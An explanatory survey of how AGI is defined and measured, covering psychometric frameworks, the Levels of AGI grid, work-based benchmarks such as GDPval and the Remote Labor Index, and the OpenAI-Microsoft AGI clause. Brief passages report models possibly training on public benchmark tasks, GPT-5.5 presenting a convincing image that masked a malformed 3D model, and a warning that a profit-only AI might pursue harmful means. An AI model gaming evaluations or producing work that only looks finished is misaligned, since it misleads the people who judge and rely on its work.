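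According to the same digest, ARC Prize had already begun work on a fourth version in March 2026 and planned a fifth, with releases about once a year if progress warranted them. ARC Prize's results list for late November still covered only the first three versions. After Astra's result, the foundation said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, meaning an AI's ability to make better versions of itself. A human baseline for recursive self-improvement would be hard to collect from members of the public in a 90-minute session, because most people have never been asked to do it.

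## Comparison with human mental tests

ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a player learns an unfamiliar game, which is only part of what people mean by intelligence. For more than a century, psychologists have tested people on many other abilities, from vocabulary to reaction time, and have worked out which ones tend to correlate. Some AI researchers now use the resulting list of abilities as a standard for machines.

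### From test scores to a list of abilities

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. He attributed this to a single *general factor*, or *g*. But some tests correlate more strongly than others. Suppose a thousand people take two verbal tests, on vocabulary and history, and two spatial tests, on mentally rotating shapes and mentally folding paper. The two verbal scores correlate at 0.7, as do the two spatial scores, but a verbal score and a spatial score correlate at only 0.4. The simplest explanation is that people have a verbal ability, a spatial ability and something that helps with both. *Factor analysis* is the statistical method for finding such explanations.

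Raymond Cattell and John Horn used factor analysis to separate fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge a person has acquired. They later added other abilities. In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test results and arranged human abilities in three layers. Kevin McGrew then combined the two schemes into *Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory*. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as induction and spatial scanning, at the bottom.

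Psychologists still argue about parts of the theory, including how much the broad abilities explain beyond *g*. But by the 2000s, almost all the major intelligence tests given to one person at a time followed the theory in their design, as Hendrycks, Song and colleagues note in *A Definition of AGI* (2025).

AI researchers were interested in mental tests well before language models existed. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) dates the term "psychometric AI" to 2003, when Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski used it for building machines that do well on a wide range of mental tests. *AI Evaluation* (2014) used CHC theory to argue for testing machines on abilities instead of tasks. An ability such as planning should help with many tasks, but unlike a task, it has no exact definition that testers can check a machine against.

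Most of the debate about AGI made little reference to this work. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls this surprising, since psychologists already had a definition of general intelligence. Aguilera Briones rates definitions based on mental tests highly because they draw on a century of work on test design and specify which people the machine has to match.

### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues require an AGI to match or exceed a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". The paper's 33 authors include McGrew, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models.

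Hendrycks and colleagues test ten abilities, each worth 10 points, and count a system with all 100 points as an AGI. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares these ten with the 16 broad abilities in McGrew's version of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six of the 16: smell, touch, the sense of movement, two motor abilities and specialised knowledge. They also split long-term memory into storage and retrieval, and combined two kinds of speed into one.

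| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
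| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, reacting | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. One common-sense question is whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. In a test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, a shopper picks up a can of crisps that have gone mouldy, and the system has to say whether the shopper is likely to be aware of the mould. To test memory storage, someone might ask the system to summarise the end of a draft novel that it read the day before.

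Other tasks are harder, such as a science question on the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride that many university graduates could not answer. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that full marks represent mastery of everything they test, not just a college education.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks, give examples and suggest some existing datasets, but leave the grading to human judgment, with no official panel of judges. The scores in the table are their own estimates, and they invite other people to make theirs. Because there is no fixed exam, graders can use the best tests available at the time, and a company cannot simply train its model on the questions. But different graders may give different scores, so a difference of one or two points means little. The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%.

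GPT-5's subscores were uneven. In reasoning, it earned full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation, which involves working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. It could transcribe speech but scored zero for rhythm and musical judgment. It could recognise and generate some images but scored zero on visual reasoning, such as deciding which flat patterns fold into a cube. It retrieved information fluently but scored zero for accuracy because it often made things up.

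Hendrycks and colleagues are most concerned about the score of zero for memory storage. They compare it to amnesia, since the model has to learn its context again in every interaction. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described a similar problem in February 2026, when he said that models were "kind of frozen and put out into the world" and still needed to learn continually from experience (Observer, *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs*, 2026).

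No scores appear to have been published for 2026 models. In August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for their definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5's successors would probably score higher in some areas. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, did well on ARC-AGI-3, which requires inferring unstated rules from feedback, the skill for which GPT-5 got no points. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, but without newer scores we cannot tell how close any newer model came.

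### Averaging a jagged profile

Adding up ten scores out of 10 gives the same percentage as their arithmetic mean, so GPT-5's perfect marks in mathematics make up for its score of zero in memory storage. A geometric mean would not allow this. It is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, so the zero in memory storage would make GPT-5's overall score zero.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, and proposes a measure that penalises uneven profiles. It uses a family of averages called generalized means:

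M(p) = [ (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10 ]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores as fractions, and p controls how much high scores can make up for low ones. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. When p is 0.5, it averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores reduce even more.

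A system that scores 100% on one ability and 25% on another has an average of 62.5% when p is 1, about 56% when p is 0.5, 50% when p is 0 and 40% when p is −1. If it scored 62.5% on both, its average would be 62.5% for every value of p.

Fourati calculates the average for many values of p between −1 and 1, plots the results as a curve and takes the curve's average height as the coherence-based score. The table shows his results, which use the first version's scores.

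| Average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence-based score | 7% | 24% |

Fourati replaced every zero with one millionth to keep the calculation stable, so GPT-5's geometric mean in this table is 16% rather than zero. The 16% is an artifact of that choice, since one trillionth would have given about 4%. The coherence-based score depends much less on the replacement and, with the current scores, is about 23% with it and about 22% with a true zero.

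More seriously, the measure can change a lot when the lowest score changes slightly. If a grader gave GPT-5 one point out of ten for memory storage, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 58%, but its coherence-based score would roughly double, from 23% to 48%. Fourati sees this sensitivity as an advantage. He simulates a future model with a memory score of 30% but GPT-5's other scores, and argues that the large rise in its coherence-based score reflects the value of fixing a bottleneck. But a measure that can double because of one point is hard to rely on when the scores are rough estimates.

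Fourati argues mainly that mental abilities depend on one another. In people, for example, poor working memory can hold back reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that weak abilities can be bottlenecks, and compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. This is a good reason to worry about a missing ability, but it isn't enough to decide which average to use. Ordinary IQ tests also add up scores from different parts. This is less of a problem for people because their scores are usually correlated, so few people have a profile as uneven as GPT-5's.

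Fourati also points out that GPT-5's coherence-based score is closer than its arithmetic mean to its ARC-AGI-2 results, which were about 10% or 18% depending on the version. Likewise, GPT-4's coherence-based score of 7% is close to its score of about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence because the percentages are on different scales and he uses a different benchmark for each model.

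The dispute over which average to use affects only how to describe systems that fall short of AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, not which systems meet it. No ability can earn more than 10 points, so every one of these averages reaches 100% only when all ten scores are perfect. A system with superhuman mathematics still falls short if it is missing one point for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their total can mislead, since a system with 90% overall and no memory storage would still be badly impaired, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. Fourati similarly says that no single number can capture intelligence, and would report several averages together.

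The weights raise the same issue. Hendrycks and colleagues say they weighted the ten abilities equally to prioritise breadth, and that other weightings could be reasonable. GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 52% if the weight of memory storage were doubled, and rise to 61% if the weight of mathematics were doubled instead. CHC theory does not support equal weights, because some broad abilities are more closely related to *g* than others. The weights within each ability are also debatable. For example, transcribing speech is worth 4 points, as much as theory of mind, planning and adaptation combined.

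How the list divides up abilities matters even more, and can determine whether a system gets a geometric mean of zero. If storage and retrieval counted as a single ability, as they do in the list of 16, GPT-5 would score 2 out of 10 for it. Its arithmetic mean over the resulting nine abilities would be 61%, and its geometric mean would rise from zero to 54%. Hendrycks and colleagues did not invent the split, since a later version of CHC theory also separates the two.

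### DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to list ten faculties. It gives no total score, which avoids disputes over averages. Its co-authors include Legg, who in 2007 wanted a measure of intelligence that did not refer to people.

Eight of the faculties are basic:

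- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning, resisting impulses and switching strategies

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, Burnell and colleagues treat attention, metacognition and social cognition as separate faculties. They count knowledge as part of memory and leave out speed.

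They propose evaluating systems in three stages. First, testers give the system a wide range of tasks that target particular abilities and vary in difficulty and format. The tasks should be private, so the system cannot have trained on them, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results.

Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

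Finally, the testers work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. A system might beat 80% of people at reasoning but only 30% at social cognition. The profile reports both figures, with the uncertainty in each, and does not average them. Burnell and colleagues say that a system that lags behind people in any of the ten faculties clearly lacks the generality of human intelligence.

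They describe a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the people in the sample. This understates the system's performance, because most people are below the median on at least one faculty. If scores on the faculties were independent, only about one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. The scores are probably correlated, so the true proportion would be higher, but still well below half.

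Burnell and colleagues found that good tests were scarcest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. DeepMind therefore held a competition to create such tests on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced $200,000 in prizes: $10,000 each for the top two entries in each of the five categories, and four grand prizes of $25,000.

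The results came out on June 1, 2026. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that one grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The article also reports complaints that another winning entry was obviously written by an AI. It is an opinion piece that bases this accusation on an online discussion, and a test written by an AI could still be sound.

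One winner in the executive functions category was Turn Bench, a set of simple games whose goals or rules change partway through. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by Turn Bench co-author zxsimon, describes a game in which the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku spent five days of game time on a farm it could no longer finish, identified this as a mistake, and chose to keep building.

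In another game, creatures fight one another, and the player has to work out which ones are strongest against each opponent. Qwen3-30B, a small Chinese model, found a good match on its third turn but spent many more turns rechecking bad matches. By the time it settled on a plan, the rules were about to reverse. All five people who tried the games found them easy, but DeepMind's protocol uses a much larger, representative sample. zxsimon also acknowledges that the results may not predict how models perform in real work.

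Burnell and colleagues illustrate their profiles with three hypothetical systems, and the competition asked for tests rather than profiles, so neither shows how any real model performs.

### What human tests measure in a machine

Psychologists call a test *reliable* if its results are consistent and *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure (*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, 2025). Reliability is a problem with machines because, as Burnell and colleagues note, a model may give wildly different results when it repeats a task. According to Rojas (2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*), DeepMind later released a benchmark of 544 prompts that tests whether a model answers simple everyday questions correctly every time.

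Validity is harder to establish. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that a psychological test is more than a list of questions, because it comes with a statistical model of how people answer them. In simplified form, the model is:

Answer = baseline + loading × trait + the effects of other traits

A test question's loading is how strongly a trait influences the answer, and psychologists estimate it from a particular human population. The paper's example is a personality question about open-mindedness. In a language model, open-mindedness might influence the answer less than it does in people, or the answers might not depend on the same set of traits. In either case, we can't use the formula estimated from people to interpret the model's answer. The same reasoning applies to tests of ability.

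GPT-4 got full marks for writing but scored zero on tasks about letters, such as finding the missing one in "do_r". A person who could write a good essay would have no trouble with the missing letter. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute GPT-4's failure partly to the way it processes text, in chunks that are often longer than a letter. This means that a task used to test basic literacy in people was partly testing the effect of GPT-4's input format.

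A language model's knowledge can make it seem better at reasoning than it is. People usually build a large vocabulary by working out what unfamiliar words mean, so a vocabulary test gives some indication of their reasoning ability. A language model learns its vocabulary from far more text than anyone could read. Hendrycks and colleagues graded GPT-4 at 8 out of 10 for knowledge and 0 out of 10 for reasoning. A person who scored that high for knowledge would be very unlikely to score that low for reasoning.

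CHC theory may also miss abilities that matter for machines. Factor analysis finds abilities by looking at how people differ, so it can't detect one that everybody has to the same degree. For example, almost every healthy adult can remember meeting someone yesterday, so a test of this ability would reveal almost no differences between them. A machine might match people on every ability that varies between them and still lack one that they all share. Burnell and colleagues partly guard against this by also drawing on brain imaging, laboratory experiments and studies of patients. They still expect their list to need revision, especially as machines develop abilities that people don't have.

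To address some of these concerns, Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to rephrase questions or use similar new ones, which helps catch models that have trained on the test questions. They also define their standard in terms of tasks rather than datasets, so a high score on one dataset does not prove that a system can do the task. These precautions help to show that a model can do what a task requires, but not that the task measures the same underlying ability in a model as in a person.

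This matters little to someone who only wants to know whether a machine can do the listed tasks, because they can watch it do them. As with a machine's score on the bar exam, the problem arises when testers draw conclusions about everything else a well-educated adult can do. Psychologists have studied how people's scores relate to their other abilities and to success at work. There is much less evidence of this kind for machines, even on whether their scores share a general factor. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance in the real world.

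Aguilera Briones points out that Hendrycks and colleagues do not specify whether a system may wait for someone to give it each task or must also be able to act on its own, so even full marks would leave that question open.

The two groups disagree about whether a machine may use outside help. Hendrycks and colleagues regard large context windows (the amount of text a model can consider at once) and internet searches as workarounds that hide weak memory. They argue that long contexts require a lot of computation and cannot hold weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues care about what a system can do rather than how, so they would test the whole product with its built-in tools. A model that saved notes about a novel and read them the next day could therefore get credit for remembering it.

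Burnell and colleagues note that if an AI system looks up a historical date online, a memory test measures its ability to search instead. They recommend deciding case by case which tools to allow, and giving the human participants the same ones. This makes the comparison fairer, but a memory test with internet access no longer tests people's memory either.

### Reaction time

Hendrycks and colleagues give speed the same weight as reasoning. Their ten speed tests include saying "hello" immediately after reading an instruction, naming the colour of an image as quickly as possible, and drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. GPT-4 and GPT-5 got points only on the reading, writing and arithmetic parts of these tests. Hendrycks and colleagues note that GPT-5 processed images and sound slowly, and often took a long time to answer when reasoning at length.

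Reaction time belongs in CHC theory because people who react faster tend to do slightly better on other mental tests. One explanation is that both depend on how efficiently the brain processes information. A machine's reaction time also depends on its chips, its internet connection and how many people are using it. The same model could score higher on faster hardware while giving the same answers. The circle-drawing test is an especially odd choice because Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to exclude motor skills.

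Burnell and colleagues agree that speed is partly cognitive, since someone with a better strategy solves a problem sooner. But they leave it off their list because it depends so much on hardware and networks, and they recommend measuring it separately on every kind of task. They still consider it important in practice. A self-driving car has to notice a hazard in time to avoid it, and a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

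Leaving out speed would make little difference to the published totals. GPT-4 would stay at 27%, and GPT-5 would rise from 57% to 60%.

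## Definitions based on levels of skill and paid work

Mental tests divide intelligence into abilities, and a machine may not have the same ones as people. A simpler approach is to compare what a machine produces with what skilled people produce. Some definitions compare the two task by task, and others are based on how much paid work the machine could do.

### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify systems as narrow or general and rate each one's performance from level 0 to level 5. They judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it, and do not require it to have physical abilities.

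| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
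| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids better than the world's top scientists, so it is superhuman but narrow. Deep Blue is also narrow and is one level lower. ChatGPT is general, but only at the Emerging level. Morris and colleagues put the pocket calculator, which Musser calls superhuman, at Level 0 because they do not count it as AI.

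Later papers sometimes get these placements wrong. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) reports AlphaGo's rating as superhuman, one level too high. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) puts "ChatGPT4.5" at Level 1, although no model with a name like that existed in 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, correctly reports ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI". The original paper can be confusing because it also lists leading language models as Competent Narrow AI for a few tasks, such as short essays and simple coding. Their overall rating was lower because they were still Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. In 2025, Morris and colleagues revised the paper and renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", but kept the 2023 ratings.

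From Level 2 (Competent) upwards, models are compared with adults who have the relevant skill. If one adult in fifty can program, a model that writes better code than 40% of those programmers outperforms almost 99% of all adults but still falls short of Competent. The same model would rank near the top under DeepMind's later framework of ten faculties, which uses a broad sample of educated adults.

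The grid does not specify which tasks count or how many a general system must master. Morris and colleagues say that a system must reach a given level on "most" cognitive tasks, but they expect the required proportion to be very high, though probably below 100%. A system that matches the median skilled adult on 70 of 100 tasks would be a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but only an Emerging AGI if it means 90%. The classification also depends on how finely the list divides tasks, as it did with mental abilities.

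Morris and colleagues also leave open whether some tasks should be compulsory. They regard learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help as essential to generality, so a system that passed 95% of the tasks might still fail for lacking one of these. They want a benchmark that testers keep adding to, and they say anyone can show that a system is not an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Taken literally, this would require a system to do every task that people typically can, although they say a perfect record is unnecessary.

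Morris and colleagues also use the grid to compare other definitions. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that leading language models were already AGI, a view that corresponds to Level 1. Legg's earlier description of AGI, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, is closest to Level 2. Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's work-based definition to Level 4.

### Jobs as the test

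In a 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an *employment test*. To pass, machines must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. The fraction of these jobs they can do acceptably measures progress towards human-level AI.

That fraction would be the same whether one general machine did the jobs or many narrow ones did. Engineers could in principle write a separate program for every occupation, and together the programs would pass the test, although none could learn a second job. Nilsson was aware of this and argued against building special-purpose systems. He wanted a single system that had some built-in abilities and could learn any job from teaching and experience, much as a new employee does.

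OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's test because it requires machines to outperform people, and it also requires autonomy. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy separately, on a scale that runs from a tool under a person's full control to an agent that works alone. They point out that a developer could build an AGI and choose not to let it act on its own.

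"Most" is as unclear in the charter as in the grid. In an economy with 60 workers who earn $20,000 a year and 40 who earn $100,000, a machine that outperforms only the lower-paid group could do 60% of the jobs, but those jobs account for 23% of wages. Whether it does "most economically valuable work" depends on whether we count jobs or wages.

The charter does not say whether physical work counts either. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not mean to include it, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence of what OpenAI meant by a phrase it had published three years earlier. Morris and colleagues also object that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined economic value. A parent looking after a child, for instance, uses the same skills as a nanny who is paid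 to do it.

Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, suggested a simpler economic test, in which an AI has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Morris and colleagues like the idea of a long, realistic task but warn that an AI whose only target is profit might pursue it in harmful ways.

### How the wording changes the forecast

Surveys of AI researchers often ask when *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) will arrive. In the largest surveys, by Katja Grace and colleagues, HLMI is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They instead ask some respondents about *full automation of labour*, which is achieved when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

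Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, treat the 2023 survey of AI researchers as the most recent large one. Its respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later. In the survey a year earlier, the dates were 2060 and 2164, a difference of 104 years.

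If anything, full automation should come first. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires machines to be in use as well as capable. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to both questions to consider feasibility, not adoption. Only the question about full automation came after questions about specific occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon. Thinking through what a surgeon does may make automation seem further away, although nobody has shown that this accounts for the gap.

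The term HLMI has also had more than one meaning. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it for machines that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a much lower standard than doing every task better than humans. According to Sarma and colleagues, even when the definition is fixed, other changes in how the question is framed can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

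The survey dates are now mostly of historical interest because the respondents answered before any of the models in the tests below existed. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median forecast for the arrival of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. But Metaculus needs checkable criteria, and Sarma and colleagues note that these set a lower bar than many common definitions of AGI.

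### Three ways of measuring work

Researchers now measure directly how well AI does work that people are paid for. Three of the best-known measures differ in the kinds of work they cover and in how they compare AI with people.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects | Software tasks |
| Human time | 7 hours on average | 29 hours on average | Seconds to many hours |
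| Human comparison | A professional's work on the same task | The freelancer's finished product | The time skilled people take |
| Score | Share of tasks on which the AI wins or ties | Share of projects on which the AI wins or ties | Length of task on which the AI succeeds half the time |
| Result | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | About 14.5 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |

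For GDPval, OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy and chose occupations in which people do much of their work on computers. Experts then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote for a customer, using a spreadsheet of prices and following World Health Organization standards. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*).

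When OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025, the best model won or tied just under half of its comparisons with professionals. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro was winning 60% of the comparisons and tying another 14%. It won more often than it lost, so it had passed the professionals on these tasks.

Scores on the public tasks may overstate how well models do similar work. Mercor, a company that sells data for training and testing AI, compared models' scores on the original public tasks and on its own extended version. Opus 5 scored 85.6% on the public tasks but 62.9% on Mercor's version. Fable 5 had the lowest public score of the five models listed, at 78.6%, but the highest on Mercor's version, at 65.3%. Mercor's tasks may be harder, but that alone would not explain the change in order. Training on the public tasks, or on similar ones, could explain both the lower scores and the change in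 order. Mercor's scores are not necessarily win rates against professionals, so they cannot be treated as a continuation of OpenAI's series.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI on projects that clients had already paid freelancers to complete. Hendrycks, who led the work on the AGI score out of 100, is a co-author. The projects come from the freelancing platform Upwork and, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. They include a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company and a new 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. The AI receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would consider its product at least as good as the freelancer's.

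The best system succeeded on only 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and Opus 4.6 on about 4% in February 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5 that July. By November 10, Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, compared with 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The Center for AI Safety says that the top score is doubling every three months, which fits these figures, but it can double at most once more because the maximum is 100%.

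Some of the increase comes from better test conditions. The first models had an hour per project and little suitable software. By July, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would. But Brand and Burnham report that the testers had already extended the time limit and added software by the time they evaluated Opus 4.5, which scored only 4%. Most of the later improvement therefore probably comes from better models.

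Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% is closer to human level than it may seem, because a human professional would not be expected to score 100%. If a second freelancer of equal skill redid every project and the judges never declared a tie, that freelancer would be expected to score about 50%. Ties would raise that score, so the right human comparison is above 50%, depending on how often two professionals would tie.

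People have to judge the work. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, it scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while the human judges scored it at 6.3%, although the AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order.

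METR measures the length of task that a model can complete, using a method described in a 2025 paper by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks and then give the same tasks to a model. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so the researchers fit a curve to the results and find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's *time horizon*. A model with a five-hour horizon fails on half of the tasks that take people five hours, though it may need only minutes to finish one. In the original paper, requiring success 80% of the time made the horizons about five times shorter.

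The human times also depend on who does the work. METR's participants were skilled but usually new to the software. In one comparison, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers to fix problems. A task that METR counts as five hours might therefore take an experienced maintainer an hour or less.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Sarma and colleagues put the horizon for Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours in December 2025, above that trend. Two months later, METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, but the confidence interval ran from 6 to 98 hours because the model could already do nearly all of the tasks. Both models are much older than Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so these figures are weak evidence of the current limit.

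### Why the scores disagree

In February 2026, Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take people nearly two working days, but on only 4% of the freelance projects. The length of the projects doesn't explain the gap well, because the model also scored only 30% on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and law tasks that take experts about two hours on average.

The Center for AI Safety also checked whether models did worse on freelance projects that had taken people longer, and found that their success rate, if anything, rose slightly. The models still could not do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours. METR's approach works for software because human time is a reasonable guide to difficulty there, but a single time horizon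 across other kinds of work would be misleading.

The kind of product matters more. Most GDPval tasks require documents or spreadsheets, which suit language models. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects that judges can assess by looking or listening, so it contains a lot of design, video and audio work. As of November, models did best at sound effects, logos, advertisements, reports and organising data. They struggled most with projects whose many files have to fit together, such as a 3D model of a house that must be correct from every side.

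The tests also differ in how much of a job they include. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the model everything it needs in one set of instructions. In APEX-Agents, the model has to find the relevant files among unrelated ones. None of the three lets the model discuss the work with a client, which is often how people find out what the client wants. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would show that AI can take over many separate tasks while people plan, delegate and check the results, but not that it can replace whole professions.

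### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, large sums of money depended on the definition of AGI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology, but the agreement excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved it. Bostrom told TRT World that, for practical purposes, one might call AGI the level of intelligence at which OpenAI chooses to end its obligations to Microsoft.

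In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial definition in 2023. Under it, OpenAI would achieve AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition is much more precise than the charter's reference to economic value, but it has little to do with general intelligence. A narrow system could meet it by selling well enough, while a machine that could do everything a person can might never meet it if competitors offered the same thing cheaply.

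In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, a decision that had belonged to OpenAI's board. OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI. The companies did not announce what test the panel would use.

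OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030, up to a total limit, regardless of its technological progress, and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. OpenAI's president said in September that AGI had arrived, but by then the payments no longer depended on whether it had.

### Ability, price and adoption

The main objection to defining intelligence by work is that the amount of work machines do depends on more than their ability. For example, if the law requires a doctor to make every diagnosis, a machine that diagnoses better than any doctor will replace none of them. If the law changes, the machine's share of the work may rise without any change in the machine. Morris and colleagues therefore argue that a definition of AGI should require only the potential to do the work.

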